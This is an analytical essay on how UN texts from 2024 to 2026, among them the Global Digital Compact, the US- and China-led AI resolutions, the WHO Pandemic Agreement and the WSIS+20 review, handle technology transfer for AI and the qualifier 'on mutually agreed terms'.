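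Developing countries did better on open technology. In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators added AI models to their list of digital public goods, which are software, data and other digital resources that anyone can freely use and adapt. In Rev. 2 they encouraged international partnerships to widen access to open AI models, open training data and "compute", the processing power that AI needs. They kept this sentence in Rev. 3, and the final text still includes open models, compute and training.

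An open model is arguably a form of technology transfer on better terms than any UN clause has achieved. The owner publishes it under a licence, and an engineer in the poor country can download it the same afternoon for free. The owner consents once, for everybody, so the country does not have to negotiate. If the palm-oil mills wanted an AI system to predict when their tanks would fail, an open model would probably be the place to start.

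The arrangement has two gaps. The partnerships cover only open models, so if the best system for the job is a company's closed model, the mills must again seek access on mutually agreed terms. Downloading an open model also does not provide the chips to run it or the people to adapt it. Rev. 3 offered training programmes and cooperation on "affordable compute resources", but without a fund, it was unclear who would pay for either.

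### What the adopted text promises

Governments adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024. It does not require them to transfer technology or to make companies do so. In its only specific commitment on transfer, paragraph 21(f), governments again promise to promote knowledge-sharing and technology transfer initiatives "on mutually agreed terms".

A developing country's lawyer could still use a few parts of the text. Paragraph 18 begins with "equitable and affordable access to digital technologies" and then counts technology transfer as part of digital access. On a generous reading, this implies that transfers should be affordable. The Compact comes no closer to concessional terms, and the paragraph only recognises what such access can achieve, without committing anyone to provide it.

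Paragraph 21(f) also refers to Sustainable Development Goal 17, which includes target 17.7. A country could therefore argue that the Compact preserves its claim to concessional terms for the software that controls the mills' waste-water tanks. Principle 8(l) applies to the whole Compact, including the AI chapter. In a sense, then, governments agreed to technology transfer for AI, but only as one of the things that partnerships are meant to provide.

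The text suits technology owners better, since all four mentions of transfer require their agreement. Paragraph 19 also treats transfer mainly as a result of countries adopting laws that encourage innovation and investment. This is close to the State Department's 1993 argument for strong patent protection. But the paragraph also mentions international conditions, so developing countries can answer that they did not create all of the obstacles.

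The G77's request of 7 February on intellectual property had no visible effect on the drafts of the Compact. Rev. 1 does not mention the subject. Rev. 2 and Rev. 3 each mention it once, in a clause on people's control over their data, as something the law should protect.

The group's request for monitoring also made little progress. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General's annual progress report could have covered "financial commitments and pledges", but the co-facilitators left this out of Rev. 1. Neither draft called for reporting on technology transfer. By contrast, the WTO's clause for the poorest countries, though weak, produced reports from which Moon could count programmes.

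The technology industry had been fairly comfortable with the Compact from the beginning. In April, CCIA (2024) called the zero draft "a good start", when two of the draft's three mentions of technology transfer had no qualifier. On the day of adoption, CCIA (2024) wrote that the UN would establish three new bodies for AI, one of them to pool "development-oriented funds". Developing countries had obtained less than that, because governments had agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but had only asked the Secretary-General for options on funding.

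## The same dispute in other UN texts on AI and technology, 2024 to 2026

The Compact's chapter on AI does not mention technology transfer, but two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 do. The United States led the first, in March, and China led the second, in July. Both governments accepted the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", and neither resolution provides for concessional or preferential terms.

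### The American and Chinese resolutions

The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had more than 50 sponsors when the UN circulated it on 11 March. They included Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, as well as Sweden and Zambia, whose ambassadors were drafting the Compact. According to a UN press release, the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. It became resolution 78/265.

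The phrase appears four times in the text, twice in connection with technology transfer. In paragraph 4(a), governments recognise technology transfer on mutually agreed terms as "an important aspect of building capacity". Paragraph 4(f) calls on them to help developing countries by "urgently mobilizing" the means of implementation, and lists such transfer first.

Three weeks earlier, the United States had asked for transfer language in the Compact to be both "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". Its own resolution left out "voluntary", perhaps partly as a concession to win every country's support. The G77 could have cited that omission in April, when it objected to "voluntary" in the Compact's zero draft. But the resolution weakened the group's other objection, to "on mutually agreed terms", because developing countries had just accepted that phrase for AI.

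The UN General Assembly adopted China's text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), as resolution 78/311 on 1 July. It had more than 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" appears twice in the resolution, both times applied to technology transfer.

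The Chinese resolution is slightly weaker on transfer than the American one. Its paragraph 5 only "encourages" governments to increase cooperation, including transfer, whereas the American text "calls upon" them to act. The Chinese text is clearer about who should help, naming developed countries first and then developing countries able to do so. It also has more detail on training courses, research laboratories and national AI plans. China negotiates alongside the G77, but Chinese companies own AI technology too, so its government may have had its own reasons to keep the owner's veto over transfer.

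On the day the resolution was adopted without a vote, China's ambassador also criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. Mutual agreement does not remove this kind of obstacle. An American company and the palm-oil mills could agree terms for a sale of AI chips, and the US government could still block the export. Both resolutions favour a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against such controls, though neither mentions them.

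### A definition, in a treaty on pandemics

The two AI resolutions did not define the phrase. Governments did define its older form, "as mutually agreed", in the *WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a treaty text covering vaccines, medicines and tests that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Footnote 8 defines it as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", and adds that the definition leaves countries' rights and duties under other international agreements unchanged.

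The negotiators had the COVID-19 pandemic in mind. In Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025), the lawyer Ellen 't Hoen recalls that by October 2021 high-income countries had administered 133 vaccine doses per 100 people, compared with four in low-income countries. Drug companies had mostly refused developing countries' requests to share patents and manufacturing know-how.

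Developed countries wanted the pandemic treaty to describe technology transfer as "voluntary", a word the G77 had opposed in the Compact. The pharmaceutical industry argued that leaving it out would discourage investment in research, Alexandra Finch reports in the Global Observatory's *How the Landmark Pandemic Agreement Addresses Technology Transfer* (2025). Developing countries replied that defining transfer as voluntary would make it harder for them to use compulsory licences, and that the definition could spread to other agreements.

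The argument over a definition lasted about two months. The sequence below comes from *No assurance of technology transfer during pandemic outbreaks* by Ramakrishnan, who works for the Third World Network and is critical of the result.

| Date (2025) | Proposed definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Transfer on "fair and most favourable terms", including "concessional and preferential terms", and on mutually agreed terms | Developed countries wanted "voluntary"; developing countries wanted protection for compulsory measures |
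| After 21 February | A "mutually agreed process", without affecting measures under national law | Developing countries thought this meant "voluntary" |
| 25 March | The same, without "mutually" | No agreement |
| 11 April | "Willingly undertaken" instead of "agreed process" | Developing countries refused |
| Late on 11 April | The final footnote, which defines "as mutually agreed" and not "technology transfer" | Most developing countries accepted reluctantly |

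The February proposal was close to the Biodiversity Convention's 1992 clause, including its concessional terms, but developing countries rejected it. They apparently cared more about keeping the right to override an owner than about a promise of favourable terms. That is understandable, since a government can grant a compulsory licence without the company's consent, which a concession requires.

The footnote makes clear that a government that accepts "as mutually agreed" in this treaty keeps any right it already has to issue compulsory licences, for example under the WTO's intellectual property rules. 't Hoen thinks this compromise removed the danger of a restrictive definition. Ramakrishnan objects that it treats a pandemic like an ordinary market and offers developing countries no concessional terms. Both seem right, because a country with a vaccine factory and suitable patent laws has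 kept a useful power, while a country with neither has gained very little. Negotiators also failed to agree on a way to compel companies to share trade secrets across borders, so even a country that can manufacture vaccines may get the right to use a patent without the know-how.

It is less clear what "willingly" adds. Developing countries had kept the word "voluntary" out of the text, but Germany stated at the end of the talks that it understood transfer under the treaty to be voluntary. The footnote also does not specify whether the company, its government or both must be willing.

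The Pandemic Agreement defines "as mutually agreed" as willingly *and* on mutually agreed terms, so "on mutually agreed terms" might not by itself mean willingly. A developing country could argue that the Compact, which uses only the second phrase, requires agreement on the terms of a transfer but not a free decision to make one. A transfer by a foreign software company that accepts a joint venture as a condition of entering a market would then meet the requirement. The argument is a stretch, however, and the definition applies only to the Pandemic Agreement.

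Once the phrase had been defined, developed countries wanted to use it more widely. On 15 April the French co-chair proposed attaching it to technology transfer throughout the treaty. African countries, Malaysia, Bangladesh and Indonesia protested that the compromise had covered only two articles. They lost on most of the others but kept the phrase out of the article on publicly funded research. Malaysia argued that a government paying for research should be free to set its own conditions, and Norway proposed replacing "technology transfer" with "enabling access to technology", which left no mention of transfer for the phrase to qualify.

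None of this is binding yet, because the treaty opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Governments had aimed to have the annex ready for May 2026, but in November 2026 they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

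### The AI panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments spent the first half of 2025 negotiating the details of the Compact's scientific panel on AI and its annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. In the second revision of the draft (UN, 2025), the list of subjects for the Dialogue mentioned developing countries' needs only as "capacity gaps".

The G77 and China said they could not support this draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, reported that the bloc wanted more capacity-building and more help for developing countries in writing AI policies and laws. It does not list technology transfer among the bloc's demands.

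A week later they had most of the wording they had asked for on capacity-building. The third revision, UN (2025), expanded "capacity gaps" to cover access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. It also added open-source software and open AI models to the Dialogue's subjects, and added a paragraph on how UN agencies could help.

The General Assembly kept these additions in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025). The paragraph on UN agencies follows paragraph 9 of China's 2024 resolution almost word for word, including the phrase "tailored assistance". But the new resolution omits paragraph 5 of China's text, which contains the clause on technology transfer, so it has neither a request for transfer nor the usual limit on it.

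The agencies are to work "within their respective mandates and resources", so the resolution gives them no extra money. It calls for voluntary contributions from donors, but only to run the panel and the Dialogue, including travel for people from developing countries. A ministry in a poor country could therefore send an official to Geneva to discuss its shortage of computers, but the trip would not necessarily help it get any.

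Governments also became more cautious about what the Dialogue should lead to. The second revision provided for a chapter on AI governance in the Compact's high-level review, the third for a separate resolution, and the fourth, UN (2025), for negotiations on a declaration. In the final text, the two co-chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". A negotiated declaration would have given the G77 a better chance to propose a clause on transfer and force other governments to respond.

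### The WSIS review and the vote of November 2025

The G77 had such an opening in the autumn of 2025, when governments reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) after twenty years. Paragraph 4 of the zero draft listed what developing countries needed to take part fully, including "the sharing, transfer and development of technology". It attached no condition, although governments at Tunis in 2005 had called for transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

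For once the G77 only had to defend the existing text. In its October edits, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) published as *Zero Draft*, the group changed a call for "attention" to technology transfer into a call for "support" for it. It left the transfer unqualified and did not ask for favourable terms.

The United States inserted "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms", the wording it had wanted for the Compact in February 2024. Its edits, also posted by UN DESA, applied the idea well beyond technology transfer. In paragraph 11, people in all communities would "voluntarily use digital technologies on mutually agreed terms". Read literally, this covers anyone who uses a messaging app, and they would presumably meet the condition by accepting the company's terms of service.

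The two sides' positions on money and market power also differed widely. The G77 proposed a UN mechanism to monitor progress on digital divides and raise funds. The United States appears to have changed a call to "develop" ways of financing internet connections into one to "consider potential" ways. It put the whole section on the digital economy in brackets, the usual sign that a delegation has not accepted a passage. That section included a paragraph on tackling "concentrations of technological capacity and market power", an idea that had been kept in the Compact through its negotiations.

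In its earlier submission to the review, summarised in CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, the G77 did ask for predictable and concessional *funding* for digital development. This is easier for a government to grant, because it can lend its own money at below-market rates without asking a company to lower a price. The edits to paragraph 4 record each side's opening position, before governments met in New York on 16 and 17 December to conclude the review.

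Before that meeting, a committee vote showed how far the United States had moved from its 2024 position. On 26 November, the Second Committee, which handles the General Assembly's economic business, passed a resolution on digital technology for sustainable development by 174 votes to 2, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Argentina and the United States voted against it, and Israel abstained.

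The reasons that the United States and Argentina gave the day before the vote went well beyond technology transfer. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's Economic and Financial Committee, the American delegate said the United States was disengaging from most of the committee's resolutions that year because they repeated the same disputes and did nothing for peace and security, the UN's core task. Argentina's delegate also wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, and wanted the committee to concentrate on economic growth and free markets. Argentina had already withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Compact. Both countries had also opposed resolutions on trade and commodities that week.

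The vote still matters for the phrase. In March 2024 Argentina and the United States both sponsored a resolution that included technology transfer. If a delegation now quotes the 2025 resolution to either country, it can reply that it voted against that text.

### Requests and offers in 2026

The G77 kept asking for technology transfer without the qualifier "on mutually agreed terms". On 13 January 2026, at the first consultations on the Global Dialogue, it said that talks on AI governance "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer". It wanted the transfer to come in particular from developed countries. At the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Uruguay repeated the request on the group's behalf. It did not mention mutual agreement, but it also did not ask for favourable or concessional terms.

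Under the Compact's zero draft, an AI fund would have been running since 2025. Governments instead asked the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary financing options. The G77 welcomed the report in January. In July it asked governments to start "operationalizing" the options, which suggests that it did not think they had done enough.

According to the G77's summary, the scientific panel's preliminary report found that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated. This gave the group new evidence for its case, but it does not establish that the countries with much more of these resources owe anything to the others.

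Before the Dialogue, two coalitions of civil-society groups issued a statement asking governments to apply the Rio principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). They argued that a few American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and drew value from developing countries on unfair terms. They also proposed a publicly owned computing facility that researchers in those countries could use.

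The comparison with Rio is only partly convincing. Developed countries acknowledged in 1992 that they command technology and money, and this is as relevant to AI as to the environment. The other basis of the principle was their pollution, which scientists could measure and trace to particular countries. It is harder to find an equivalent for AI. The comparison is also awkward for the G77 because China, its negotiating partner, would be among those asked to pay.

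Meanwhile AI was reaching developing countries by other routes, including the open models (also called open-weight models) that the Compact encourages. These tend to be less capable than the best closed models, but the palm-oil mills do not need the newest model to predict when a tank will fail. However, no UN text obliges a developer to publish its next model.

The other route is sales and aid from the two leading AI powers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad, backed by government loans and guarantees. A few days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to share Chinese AI products and experience, especially with developing countries.

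Such deals satisfy "on mutually agreed terms". Some could even be concessional, if a government lends at below the market rate. A poor country with two rival suppliers may get a better price than it could by citing a UN clause. But the seller's government chooses which countries to favour and can change its mind. A country that neither power is seeking to win over has little to bargain with.

Governments will next reopen the Compact's wording at its high-level review, scheduled for the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. They can also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.
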